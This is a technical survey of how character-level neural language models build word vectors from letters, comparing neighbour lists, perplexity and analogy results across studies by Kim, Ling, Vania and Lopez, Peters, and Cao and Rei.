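A filter's scores for *big* and *fat* have the same total as its scores for *fig* and *bat*, because the two pairs have the same letters in the same places. A filter that gives high scores to *big* and *fat* must therefore also give a high score to *fig* or *bat*. This restriction matters less when the mixed strings aren't words, since a high score for a string that never occurs does no harm.

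The highway layers don't have this problem, because a unit in W_H y + b_H adds up the weighted outputs of many filters. Its constant can be low enough that the unit becomes active only when several filters respond together, for example to a *b* at the start and *ig* at the end. The network can then separate *big* from *fig* and *bat* and give *big* whatever values help to predict the next word. The design alone therefore makes it plausible that a word's use first reshapes its vector in the highway layers.

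### A component that every word shares

Pooling also affects the cosines, because each entry of the pooled vector is the largest of several tanh values and so tends to be high. As a simplification, suppose that a filter's scores at different positions are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The average score is then 0, but the largest of n scores averages (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for the five positions of a width-3 filter in *while*.

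If every entry of every vector is around 0.67, all the vectors point roughly the same way. For two unrelated words whose entries have mean m and variance s², the dot product is about m² per entry and the squared length is about m² + s² per entry. So

cos ≈ m² / (m² + s²) ≈ 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.08) ≈ 0.85

Two words with nothing in common would score 0.85.

Real scores are neither independent nor evenly spread, so the true figure could be quite different. But a shared component requires only a filter whose average output over the vocabulary is not 0. Training does not push that average to 0, because the layers above have their own constants that can absorb an offset. Padding can add to the effect. Kim and colleagues pad short words with zeros to the length of the longest word, and a run of only padding scores tanh(b) for every word. If pooling includes those runs, no short word's entry can fall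 below tanh(b).

The shared component probably survives the highway layers too, since the values they carry over keep their offset and the new values are never negative. The closest measurement is of ELMo, a 2018 system that also builds its word vectors with letter filters and highway layers. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) compared random pairs of words in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found that the average cosine was clearly raised in every layer except ELMo's letter-built input layer. That layer ends with a linear projection, which Kim's model lacks and which could remove the offset, so the result doesn't show whether Kim's vectors keep the shared component. Kim and colleagues' table doesn't show this either, because they print neighbours without cosines and don't mention centring.

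### Filters that do not match morphemes

Kim and colleagues expected each filter to learn a morpheme and the later layers to build a word's meaning out of those morphemes. To check, they found the letter sequences that gave each filter its highest value. These were generally not valid morphemes, although a two-dimensional plot of the sequences separated word beginnings from word endings.

The model may still use morphemes, because the top-scoring sequences give only a partial picture of a filter. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, found this for networks that read whole words and classify reviews. One filter gave its highest score to "still working perfect", mainly because of the third word, but it also responded to "works as good" because of the first. They also found that many pooled values are accidental, because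 some sequence has to score highest even if none matches the filter well. Discarding the lowest-scoring pooled values for each filter, about 44% of the total, slightly raised accuracy on film reviews. A letter filter also has to produce a value for every word, so some of the 1,100 entries are probably accidental too.

Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*. They trained a network with the same number and widths of filters as Kim's small model, but no highway layer, to label Finnish, Spanish and Swedish words with features such as tense, gender and number. Then they split each prediction into the part due to a chosen set of letters and the part due to the rest. In the Spanish adjective *económicas*, the letter *a* contributed most to "feminine" and the final *s* contributed most to "plural", which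 matches Spanish grammar.

For almost all models across the three languages, the most influential letters matched linguists' hand-marked segments in at least half of the cases. The match rate was between 76% and 93% when Godin and colleagues accepted either of the two most influential unbroken runs of letters. A stem could also outweigh an ending. Most words in *-a* are feminine, but in the verb *gusta* ("likes") the stem *gust* counted against that label, and the network classified the word correctly.

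This network was trained on grammatical labels, which encourages learning morphemes much more strongly than predicting the next word does. Godin and colleagues also measured how letters affect the final output, whereas Kim and colleagues inspected single filters. Both results can be true, because a network can rely on the plural *-s* through many filters together without any single filter representing it.

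### The neighbour lists

Kim and colleagues' table shows results from their large models, trained on lower-cased Penn Treebank text. The word-level model has no vectors for the last three query words because they were not in the training vocabulary.

| Query | Word-level model | Letters, before highway | Letters, after highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| *while* | although, letting, though, minute | chile, whole, meanwhile, white | meanwhile, whole, though, nevertheless |
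| *his* | your, her, my, their | this, hhs, is, has | hhs, this, their, your |
| *you* | conservatives, we, guys, i | your, young, four, youth | we, your, doug, i |
| *richard* | jonathan, robert, neil, nancy | hard, rich, richer, richter | eduard, gerard, edward, carl |
| *trading* | advertised, advertising, turnover | heading, training, reading, leading | trade, training, traded, trader |
| *computer-aided* | – | computer-guided, computerized, disk-drive, computer | computer-guided, computer-driven, computerized, computer |
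| *misinformed* | – | informed, performed, transformed, inform | informed, performed, outperformed, transformed |
| *loooook* | – | look, cook, looks, shook | look, looks, looked, looking |

(The published table prints *turnover* twice for *trading*.)

Before the highway layers, the nearest neighbours of the five known words are almost all words with similar spelling, as expected from the argument about pooling. All four neighbours of *his* are one edit away, and so are *chile*, *whole* and *white* for *while*.

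After the highway layers, 14 of the 20 neighbours of the known words are new. The six that remain include some of the worst. *Whole* is still the second neighbour of *while*, and *hhs* has moved from second to first for *his*, ahead of *their* and *your*. Kim and colleagues call *hhs* a clear mistake and suggest the small training set as a possible cause.

Of the 14 new neighbours, *though* and *nevertheless* are the best evidence that the model captures meaning. Both express a contrast, as *while* can, and neither is spelled like *while*. A shared part of speech doesn't explain why *nevertheless* is a neighbour, because it is an adverb and *while* is a conjunction. But all three words often open a sentence, so a model trained to predict the next word might group them for that reason, even if it captures nothing about contrast.

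Grammar alone could explain why *we* and *i* are neighbours of *you*, and why *their* and *your* are neighbours of *his*, since personal pronouns come before the same verbs and possessives come before the same nouns. If the layer sorted words by meaning, *her* would be a good candidate for the closest neighbour of *his*, since both refer to a single third person. *Her* is second in the word-level model's list for *his* but absent from the letter-based model's list. Neither grammar nor meaning explains *Doug*, a neighbour of *you* that shares the letters *ou* with it.

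*Eduard*, *gerard*, *edward* and *carl* are all men's first names, like *richard*, and the first three also end in *-ard*. Each is four edits from *richard*, compared with two or three for the earlier neighbours *hard*, *rich*, *richer* and *richter*, but the network still seems to have picked these names partly by their last letters. The word-level model, which has no access to letters, lists *jonathan*, *robert*, *neil* and *nancy*.

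*Trade*, *traded* and *trader* are close to *trading* in meaning and share its first four letters so, as with *cat* and *cats*, we can't tell whether spelling or meaning makes them neighbours. The list does change, though, from words that mostly share the ending *-ading* before the highway layer to words that share the stem after it.

Before the highway layers, none of the 20 letter-based neighbours appears in the word-level list for the same query. Afterwards five do, all very common function words: *though*, *their*, *your*, *we* and *i*. This comparison is rough, and the word-level lists are a poor standard, since they include *minute* as a neighbour of *while* and *conservatives* as a neighbour of *you*.

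The neighbours of the unseen words changed much less. Eight of the 12 stayed the same, and the four new ones (*computer-driven*, *outperformed*, *looked* and *looking*) all share long runs of letters with the query. One possible explanation is that the layers learned specific adjustments for words they met often in training. They have enough capacity for this, since two highway layers on 1,100 entries contain about 4.8 million weights, a quarter of the whole model, and the vocabulary has only 10,000 words. Another possible explanation is that the unseen words are easy cases, since the similar-looking *informed* is a sensible neighbour for *misinformed*. The table doesn't include an unseen word whose spelling points to the wrong meaning, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

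Kim and colleagues do not explain how they chose the eight words, and they give no score for the vocabulary as a whole. The lists apparently come from one trained copy of each model, so another training run could well have produced some different neighbours.

### What the perplexity scores add

To measure what the highway layers contribute, Kim and colleagues trained the model again without them and with an ordinary layer in their place. An ordinary layer computes only g(W y + b) and has no path for carrying the old values. The columns give the perplexity on the Penn Treebank for each choice of what stands between pooling and the LSTM:

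| Model | Nothing | One highway layer | Two highway layers | One ordinary layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100.3 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 111.2 |
| Large | 84.6 | 79.7 | 78.9 | 92.6 |

In the large model, two highway layers lower perplexity by about 7%, and most of that reduction comes from the first. An ordinary layer gives a higher perplexity than no layer, though Kim and colleagues say this could be an optimisation problem.

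The highway layer's gates appear to explain its advantage over an ordinary layer. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, ran Kim's code with several variants of the layer. A residual layer, which adds its input to the new value with no gates, reached a perplexity of 91.32, about as bad as the ordinary layer. A gate only on the new value gave 82.94, and a gate only on the carried input gave 79.15, almost the same as the standard highway layer's 79.13. So the model benefits most from being able to turn down individual letter features depending on the rest of the word. Greff and colleagues suggest that some features need to change drastically depending on other features, such as the type of word, while the rest should stay as they are.

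A gate of this kind can lower perplexity without adding any meaning. For instance, it could keep the "ends in *s*" feature for *cats* and suppress it for *bus*. The model would then predict verbs better after both words, but it would have learned only about grammar. Lower perplexity shows that the layer makes the vectors more useful for predicting the next word, but not whether the useful part is meaning, grammar or a sharper distinction between words that look alike.

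The word-level models show the risk of using perplexity as a stand-in for meaning. Their neighbour lists look the least like spelling, yet the large one has a perplexity of 85.4, slightly worse than the large letter-based model without highway layers. In *Character-Word LSTM Language Models*, Verwimp, Pelemans and colleagues (2017) trained their own word-level model with 650 units per layer and reached 83.6, slightly better than that letter-based model. They also point out that Kim's small letter-based model without highway layers has a worse perplexity than the small word-level model (100.3 against 97.6), even though it has 300 units per layer against 200. So without highway layers, letters and a word table do about equally well, and the highway layers account for most of the advantage of letters on this corpus.

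The ablation is also little help in interpreting the neighbour table, because the two involve different networks. The "before highway" lists come from a model trained with highway layers, so its filters didn't need to separate similar words if the layers above did. The model without highway layers passed its pooled vectors directly to the LSTM and may have learned different filters. Kim and colleagues don't report its neighbours.

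Two smaller experiments in the paper fit the idea that the highway layers turn spelling into something closer to a word's use. Highway layers did not improve models that took word vectors from a table, which can already place *you* next to *we* if that helps. Adding table vectors to the letter-based ones made perplexity slightly worse, at 81, so the letter-based vectors seem to supply most of what a table would. Both results fit equally well if the layers capture grammar rather than meaning.

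### The same design with far more text

Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained a very similar letter network with 4,096 filters on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has about 800 million words. They say the highway layers allow the model "to learn semantic representations", citing Kim's paper. Their neighbour table doesn't test this, because its queries are typos, numbers, surnames and web addresses that the model had never seen, and for such strings a similar spelling is usually the right answer. Nearly all the neighbours are spelled like the query. Those of *incerdible* include *incredible*, *nonedible* and *extendible*, and those of *Komarski* include *Koharski*, *Konarski* and *Komanski*.

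"Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling" describes an experiment that replaced the table of output vectors p_j with a second letter network that computed them. Perplexity rose from 30.0 to 39.8. The paper reports that this network could not sufficiently separate words with similar spellings and very different meanings. Adding a small learned correction for each word brought perplexity down to 35.8. Part of the increase must come from the procedure, because the LSTM was frozen after being trained with the original table. But if a letter network with highway layers could freely assign any vector to any word, individual corrections would not have helped so much.

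Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) ran the best test of the whole idea in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*. They trained pairs of language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, on the same benchmark. Each pair built its word vectors with 2,048 letter filters and two highway layers. The layers above were an LSTM, a gated convolutional network or a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The researchers then tested the word vectors on analogies. The usual method subtracts the vector for *bird* from the vector for *birds*, adds the vector for *goat* and checks whether the nearest word is *goats*. Semantic analogies follow the pattern Athens : Greece :: Oslo : Norway.

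| Word vectors | Grammatical analogies correct | Semantic analogies correct |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe lookup table | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| Letter sequences only, no learning | 72.3% | 0.5% |
| Letter network under a 4-layer LSTM | 74.2% | 11.5% |
| Letter network under a gated convolutional network | 83.6% | 26.3% |
| Letter network under a Transformer | 87.1% | 48.8% |

The second row is a control. Peters and colleagues used a fixed rule, with no training, to turn each word's one-, two- and three-letter sequences into a vector. These vectors solved 72.3% of the grammatical analogies, so success on those is almost no evidence that a network has learned grammar, let alone meaning. The semantic analogies are a better test, because the spelling of *Oslo* gives no information about Norway.

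On the semantic analogies, the model closest to Kim's, with an LSTM on top, scored 11.5%. That is well above the control and far below GloVe, although GloVe learned from about a thousand times as much text. Peters and colleagues conclude that the word vectors capture morphology but little semantics. This seems fair for the LSTM, but it is too strong for the Transformer, which solved almost half of the analogies.

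They did not test the vectors before the highway layers, so we can't tell from the scores which layer contributed the meaning. In the last two rows, the Transformer and the convolutional network used the same letter encoder, including the highway layers, but the encoder under the Transformer solved nearly twice as many semantic analogies. The amount of meaning in a letter-built vector therefore depends heavily on the network above it.

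## Neighbour lists from other character models and other languages

Researchers studying other character-level models in the same years printed similar neighbour lists but drew opposite conclusions from them. Ling and colleagues took theirs as a sign that a network can learn from letters which words are used in similar ways, even when the spellings differ. Vania and Lopez (2017), in *From Characters to Words to in Between*, compared several models, including a version of Ling's, and concluded that character-level networks learn affixes but lose the meaning of roots.

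### Ling's C2W model

C2W stands for "character to word". Its forward and backward LSTMs each end in a 150-number state, and a linear step combines the two states into a 50-number word vector. The forward LSTM finishes on the last letter and the backward one on the first, so the model probably retains the two ends of a word more easily than its middle. Another LSTM predicts the next word from the word vectors.

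Ling and colleagues trained the model on 1 million words of Wikipedia in each of five languages: English, Portuguese, Catalan, German and Turkish. They then listed the nearest neighbours of two English words from the training text and two invented ones.

| Query | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| *increased* | reduced, improved, expected, decreased, targeted |
| *John* | Richard, George, James, Robert, Edward |
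| *Noahshire* (invented) | Nottinghamshire, Bucharest, Saxony, Johannesburg, Gloucestershire |
| *phding* (invented) | mixing, modelling, styling, blaming, christening |

*Reduced* and *decreased* are opposites of *increased*, but training does little to separate them from it, because "prices increased" and "prices decreased" are followed by much the same words, such as *by*, *to* and *sharply*. *Expected* and *targeted* share little with *increased* beyond the ending *-ed* and their use in the same sort of report.

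The list for *John* is the most impressive because all five neighbours are men's first names and none shares two consecutive letters with *John*. C2W reads capital letters, which helps it separate names from ordinary words, but capitals don't distinguish *Robert* from *Bucharest*. The model must have learned that distinction from how the words are used.

The ending of *Noahshire* carries some meaning, since *-shire* marks an English county. Only two of its five neighbours share that ending, but all five are places, so the network has linked the ending to a class of words. The five neighbours of *phding* are all *-ing* forms, and none relates to doctorates.

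Ling and colleagues also cited perplexity in support of their interpretation. They argued that a network capturing only regular features such as prefixes and suffixes would predict text worse than a lookup table, and C2W predicted better in all five languages. But a table trained on a million words has poor vectors for most of its entries, so a letter-based network could beat it on rare words through affixes alone. In Catalan, C2W's perplexity was only slightly lower, at 34.9 against 35.3 for the table.

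### Ten languages and several ways to build a word

Vania and Lopez rebuilt the competing designs in one program, so the models differed only in how they represented input words. The units were whole words, single letters, letter trigrams (runs of three), chunks from byte-pair encoding (BPE, used in many subword models), and chunks from Morfessor, a tool that splits words automatically. The ways of combining units were addition, a two-way LSTM like Ling's, and Kim's convolutional network with highway layers. They trained on about 1.2 million words in most languages. To make perplexities comparable within a language, they had every model predict the same 5,000 common words plus an "unknown" outcome.

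| Language | Word table | Letters, LSTM | Letters, convolution | Trigrams, LSTM | BPE chunks, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 41.46 | 34.25 | 36.60 | 33.59 | 33.74 |
| English | 46.40 | 43.53 | 44.67 | 42.97 | 43.30 |
| Russian | 34.93 | 28.44 | 29.47 | 27.72 | 28.52 |
| Finnish | 24.21 | 20.05 | 20.29 | 18.62 | 19.08 |
| Japanese | 98.14 | 98.14 | 91.63 | 101.09 | 96.80 |
| Turkish | 66.97 | 54.46 | 55.07 | 54.23 | 57.32 |
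| Arabic | 48.20 | 42.02 | 43.17 | 39.87 | 42.79 |
| Hebrew | 38.23 | 31.63 | 33.19 | 30.40 | 32.91 |
| Indonesian | 46.07 | 45.47 | 46.60 | 45.96 | 43.37 |
| Malay | 54.67 | 53.01 | 50.56 | 50.74 | 51.21 |

Trigrams with an LSTM gave the best results in six of the ten languages. The method of combining units mattered at least as much as the choice of units. Adding trigram vectors did worse than the word table in eight languages but gave the best result in Turkish (50.07). Vania and Lopez suspect this is because Turkish morphemes are short enough for trigrams to approximate them.

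Comparisons within each row of the table are safer than comparisons between languages, which don't establish that letters help most where words have many parts. The best model beat the word table by 25% in Turkish and by 6% in Indonesian, but the Turkish text was half the size of the English one and contained more distinct words (126,000 against 81,000), which handicaps a word table whatever the grammar. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, list data size, text type and coarse groupings of languages among the factors that have produced conflicting results on this question. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports recent work finding that morphological complexity predicts performance much more weakly once researchers control for tokenization or exposure to data.

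### Affixes without roots

Vania and Lopez listed English neighbours for frequent words, rare words and words absent from the training text, for which the word table has no vectors.

| Query | Word table | Letters, LSTM | Letters, convolution | Trigrams, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *man* (frequent) | person, anyone, children, men | mayr, many, mary, may | mtn, mann, jan, nun | mak, vill, cow, maga |
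| *including* (frequent) | like, featuring, include, includes | inclusion, insularity, includes, include | include, includes, excluding, included | include, includes, undermining, under |
| *unconditional* (rare) | nazi, fairly, joints, supreme | undamaged, unmyelinated, unconditionally, uncoordinated | unconventional, unintentional, unconstitutional, untraditional | unconstitutional, constitutional, unimolecular, medicinal |
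| *hydroplane* (rare) | molybdenum, your, imperial, intervene | hydrolyzed, hydraulics, hysterotomy, hydraulic | hydroxyproline, hydrate, hydrangea, hyena | selenocysteine, guerrillas, scrofula, seleucia |
| *uploading* (unseen) | – | musagte, mutualism, mutualists, meursault | unloading, loading, upgrading, upholding | drifted, affected, conflicted, convicted |
| *foodism* (unseen) | – | formulas, formally, fecal, foreland | fordism, dadaism, popism, endemism | tuaregs, quft, subjectivism, tune-up |

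*Man* is the clearest case for their conclusion because it has no affix, and the letter-based models return *many*, *mtn* and *mak* where the word table returns *person* and *men*. The convolutional model's list for *unconditional* also supports it. All four neighbours begin with *un-* and end with *-tional*, while the root changes from *condition* to *convention*, *intention*, *constitution* and *tradition*. Vania and Lopez suspect that letter-based models predict text well because affixes signal a word's class.

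Their summary fits the convolutional model better than the others. The letter LSTM gives *uploading* four neighbours that start with *m* and contain neither *up-* nor *-ing*, and it gives *foodism* four words that start with *f*, none with *-ism*. These lists show some sensitivity to spelling but not knowledge of affixes.

A model may also keep a root's meaning when the nearest neighbours don't show it. Vania and Lopez measured perplexity on only the words that follow a Czech noun. After nouns that occurred more than ten times in training, the letter LSTM had a lower perplexity (47.94) than the word table (56.84). If the letter-based vectors had mixed up common nouns with their lookalikes, the letter LSTM should have done worse here. Some of its advantage surely comes from Czech case endings, and ten occurrences is a low bar for "frequent". Still, the layers above can use small differences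 between two vectors that barely affect their cosine similarity, so *man* and *many* can be neighbours without the model treating them alike.

### The test with human annotation

To find out how much morphology their models had learned from letters, Vania and Lopez replaced the letters with morphological labels. Linguists had labelled each word in the Czech and Russian texts with its dictionary form and grammatical features. Labelled this way, the English word *tries*, for example, would become *try*, verb, third person, singular, present. An LSTM combined these units into a word vector.

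The annotated models reached a perplexity of 30.07 in Czech and 26.44 in Russian, against 33.59 and 27.72 for the best letter-based model, a gain of about 10% and 5%. After Czech nouns the difference was larger, at 40.86 against 50.34 for trigrams. (Adding up the annotated units instead of running an LSTM over them gave 51.80 and 41.82, worse than the plain word table.)

Models that read only letters therefore missed something that helps prediction, though not necessarily the roots. Vania, Grivas and Lopez (2018), in *What do character-level models learn about morphology?*, made the same comparison using parsers, which work out how the words of a sentence depend on each other. Parsers given annotated input beat those using a letter LSTM in ten of twelve languages, by at most two percentage points. The main cause was nouns spelled the same in two grammatical cases. For example, Russian *pis'mo*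 ("letter") is the object in "Masha reads a letter" and the subject in "on the table lies a letter". When Vania and colleagues added only case information to the letter-based parser, it rivalled the fully annotated one.

The spelling of *pis'mo* does not reveal its case. The annotators could work it out because they had the whole sentence, including the words after the noun. This is harmless in a parser, but a language model has to predict those later words, so the labels may have given away information about them and inflated the annotated models' results.

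A more recent experiment shows that better results from morpheme-like units don't prove that the morphemes caused the improvement. In Tagalog, some grammatical markers sit inside the root, as when *sulat* ("write") becomes *sumulat* ("wrote"). Antall and Saha (2026), in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, split such words into root and marker before training small translation models. This improved translation over ordinary subword chunks by 0.84 to 3.40 points on a score based mainly on shared character sequences. At two settings, they also split the same words consistently in the wrong places, and the scores changed by less than the variation between training runs. With three runs per setting, they could have missed a modest benefit from correct splits. Vania and Lopez did not include a control with incorrect splits.

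### Ten times more Czech

Raw text is much cheaper than annotated text, so Vania and Lopez asked whether letter-based models trained on more raw text could match the perplexity of a model trained with annotation. The annotated model, trained on about 1 million words, had a perplexity of 28.83 on the Czech development text.

| Training words | Word table | Trigrams, LSTM | Letters, convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
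| 1 million | 39.69 | 32.34 | 35.15 |
| 2 million | 37.59 | 36.44 | 35.58 |
| 3 million | 36.71 | 35.60 | 35.75 |
| 4 million | 35.89 | 32.68 | 35.93 |
| 5 million | 35.20 | 34.80 | 37.02 |
| 10 million | 35.60 | 35.82 | 39.09 |

None of them caught up. However, the letter-based convolutional model became steadily worse as its training text grew, and the trigram model's performance fluctuated, whereas language models normally improve with more data. Vania and Lopez point to a likely reason: they kept the list of predictable words from the original 1 million, which put models trained on more text at a disadvantage because those models may focus on other words. They call their conclusions tentative, which seems right. In Kim's German experiments, the letter-based model still led at 25 million words. The Czech runs are therefore weak evidence on whether more text would have closed the gap.

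### Reduplicated words in Indonesian

Indonesian often forms plurals by repeating a word, so *anak* is "child" and *anak-anak* is "children". Vania and Lopez estimate that reduplicated words make up 2.6% of their Indonesian text. BPE chunks gave the best overall perplexity in Indonesian but the worst after reduplicated words, at 117.2 against 99.2 for letters and 101.7 for the word table. The BPE splits explain this quite well, since BPE split only 6 of 252 reduplicated words in the right place.

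Vania and Lopez printed neighbours for two such words, using the BPE model and not a letter-based one:

- *kota-kota* ("cities"): *wilayah-wilayah* (areas), *pulau-pulau* (islands), *negara-negara* (countries), *bahasa-bahasa* (languages), *koloni-koloni* (colonies)
- *berlembah-lembah* ("have many valleys"): *berargumentasi* (argue), *bercakap-cakap* (converse), *berkemauan* (will), *berimplikasi* (imply), *berketebalan* (have a thickness)

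They expected a model sensitive to reduplication to place other forms of the same word nearby, such as *lembah* ("valley"), and they count both lists as failures. This is fair for *berlembah-lembah*, whose neighbours share the prefix *ber-* and little else. But the list for *kota-kota* does well if judged by meaning. It could have been the best example in Kim's or Ling's paper, because four of the five neighbours are kinds of place and none has a root spelled like *kota*.

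### Why similar lists lead to opposite conclusions

Neighbour lists depend heavily on the choice of query words. Vania and Lopez adapted their letter LSTM from Ling's, so the two models are closely related. Ling's queries were a man's name, a past-tense verb and two invented words with very informative endings. If Ling had also queried *man*, the answer might well have been *many* and *mary*. If Vania and Lopez had stopped at *including* and *unconditional*, their lists would have suggested a decent grasp of English word families.

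Queries whose spelling suggests the wrong meaning are especially useful, and Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein (2017) include one in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs*. They trained a bidirectional character LSTM to reproduce existing vectors for 100,000 common words, so its training targets already contained whatever meaning those vectors held. For the unseen word *lawnmower*, the nearest neighbours were *tradesman*, *bookmaker*, *postman* and *hairdresser*. The network apparently treated the compound as an occupation. For the typo *corssing*, the neighbours were *slicing*, *swaying*, *pounding* and *grasping*, but not *crossing*. Pinter and colleagues conclude that the network learns word shape well and meaning poorly, though they note surprises such as *slimy* and *watery* for *flatfish*. They attribute the weakness to the lack of context, since the network is trained on single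 words rather than sentences.

The word table gives excellent neighbours for the common word *man* but useless ones for the rarer *unconditional*, including *nazi* and *joints*. Comparing the two kinds of model on rare words will therefore suggest that using letters makes neighbours closer in meaning, while comparing them on common words will suggest the opposite. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) uses rare words. Its model builds each word's vector by adding vectors for its runs of three to six letters and, for known words, one for the whole word. The model's neighbours for *micromanaging* were *micromanage* and *micromanaged*, while those from a plain word table were *defang* and *internalise*. The examples are hand-picked, according to the caption.

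Neighbour lists depend on the candidate words as well as the query words. Vania and Lopez's English text had about 81,000 distinct words, eight times Kim's vocabulary, so more similarly spelled words could rank among the nearest neighbours. *A Joint Model for Word Embedding and Word Morphology* (2016) reports that neighbours from a letter-based model look more coherent in meaning when rare words are filtered out.

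The way a model combines letters can change a word's neighbours even when the training text stays the same. For *uploading*, the convolutional model gives sensible *-ing* words, the trigram LSTM gives past-tense verbs and the letter LSTM gives a jumble. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compares small subword models that differ mainly in how they get each chunk's vector: one looks it up in a table, and the other computes it from the chunk's bytes and their positions with a single linear step. For *nation*, the table's neighbours included *world*, *population* and *regime*, while the computed vectors gave *national*, *cation*, *ration* and *potion*. The model with computed vectors still predicted text slightly better, though it also had a separate output table, which the other lacked.

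A reader can choose which neighbours to notice, and when *reduced* is listed as a neighbour of *increased*, can count it for or against the model. The papers print four or five neighbours per query, for between four and a dozen English queries from vocabularies of many thousands of words, so a reader can nearly always find support for either view.

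## Scoring neighbours against human judgements and word frequency

A score over hundreds of words is harder to interpret selectively than a list of five neighbours, because the researcher has to choose the test words before seeing the results. When Cao and Rei published *A Joint Model for Word Embedding and Word Morphology* in 2016, they knew of no earlier work that had compared a character-level model's similarities with human ratings. On common words, their model did about half as well as a word-level one. They also found that the neighbours of *germany* could suggest that the model had learned spelling or that it had learned about Europe, depending on how many rare words they allowed in the list.

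### From a list to a number

The most common score is the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings. WordSim-353, for example, contains 353 word pairs that people rated from 0 to 10. The researcher computes each pair's cosine and checks how closely the order of the cosines matches the order of the ratings. With n pairs and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

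where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The ratings below come from a sample of WordSim-353 printed by Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*; the cosine ranks are invented.

| Pair | Human rating | Human rank | Cosine rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
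| money / cash | 9.15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| love / sex | 6.77 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| lad / brother | 4.46 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| development / issue | 3.97 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| stock / jaguar | 0.92 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The d² column adds up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Another approach is to compare each neighbour list with a reference list, such as a dictionary's synonyms or the neighbours from another model. The overlap is the share of words that the two lists have in common. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, computed it for 5,000 common English nouns in eight large language models. With lists of five, the overlap with FastText, a set of vectors from Bojanowski's letter-sequence model, averaged 0.15, which is less than one shared word per list but well above the 0.001 or so expected by chance. The overlap with the average of the other seven models was 0.51. So two reasonable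 sets of vectors can produce lists that share very few words.

To measure grammatical similarity, a researcher can tag every word with features such as case, number and tense, then count how many a query word shares with its neighbours. Analogy questions, which Peters and colleagues used, test whether the same vector offset connects many related pairs of words.

### Char2Vec

Cao and Rei's model, Char2Vec, is a variant of skip-gram. It keeps the table of context vectors but computes each word's own vector from its letters. At every gap between letters, one LSTM has read the part before the gap and another has read the part after it. A further layer merges the two states into a vector h_i for that split, and the model weights the splits:

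α_i = exp(v · tanh(W h_i)) / Σ_j exp(v · tanh(W h_j))

The word's vector is Σ α_i h_i. The hope was that splits at morpheme boundaries, such as *carry|ing*, would predict the surrounding words best and so receive the most weight.

Char2Vec's weights matched the true morpheme boundaries to some extent. Cao and Rei measured how highly the weights ranked these boundaries among all the gaps in a word, with 1 as a perfect score. On words of three or more morphemes, Char2Vec scored 0.586, against 0.500 for Morfessor and 0.261 for random guessing. Over all words, it scored 0.593, behind Morfessor (0.631) and a simple rule-based stemmer (0.705). It split *leninism* correctly but divided *government* into *gove|rnment*.

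Char2Vec was trained on 100 MB of Wikipedia, using only words that occurred more than five times. It was compared with a word-level skip-gram model trained on the same text, vectors built from co-occurrence counts, and a letter-based model without the weighted splits, which is close to Ling's C2W. MEN is a set of word pairs that people rated for relatedness, and Rare Words contains many uncommon derived words. The similarity columns cover only pairs whose words were in the training vocabulary.

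| Model | WordSim-353 | MEN | Rare Words | Semantic analogies | Syntactic analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.607 | 0.601 | 0.293 | 44.4% | 34.1% |
| Word-level skip-gram | 0.667 | 0.557 | 0.388 | 33.9% | 51.3% |
| Letters, no weighted splits | 0.361 | 0.298 | 0.317 | 1.6% | 47.2% |
| Char2Vec | 0.345 | 0.322 | 0.282 | 2.5% | 52.5% |

The two skip-gram models differ by 0.32 on WordSim-353, far too much to be chance, since the standard error of a correlation over 353 pairs is roughly 0.05. The analogy scores split the same way as the neighbour lists in earlier studies, with Char2Vec matching the word-level model on grammar but almost completely failing on meaning. Peters and colleagues' best letter-based network later did far better after training on much more text, so 2.5% is not an upper limit for letter-based models.

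More than half of the 2,034 Rare Words pairs contained a word missing from the training vocabulary, so only the letter-based models could rate them. On those pairs Char2Vec scored 0.243, and the version without weighted splits scored 0.233. Cao and Rei take the difference as a sign that learning to split words helps with unseen ones, but a gap of 0.01 is too small to support that.

These modest scores came partly from a word-level model, because Cao and Rei used frozen context vectors from word2vec. When they trained the context vectors along with the letter network, or started them at random, similarity in spelling influenced the vectors too much. They report this only in a footnote, without numbers. A similar drift towards spelling could have happened in Kim's network, which learned its output vectors jointly with its letter filters, though the two training objectives differ.

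### The effect of removing rare words

Cao and Rei listed Char2Vec's nearest neighbours twice, once from the whole vocabulary and once excluding words that occurred fewer than 100 times. Both columns use the same vectors.

| Query | Whole vocabulary | Words seen at least 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| *germany* | germaine, germanies, germain, germano, germaniae | poland, german, spain, germans, france |
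| *football* | footballer, footballing, foosball, footballers | footballer, basketball, tennis, rugby, baseball |
| *foulness* (unseen) | illness, seriousness, sickness, loudness, cuteness | illness, blindness, consciousness, hardness, weakness |

Both lists for *germany* accurately describe the same space. The words closest to *germany* are a few rare lookalikes, but among common words, other European countries rank near the top, which spelling alone could not explain. Cao and Rei suggest that the network can memorise the link between spelling and meaning for words it sees often, but relies on spelling for the rest.

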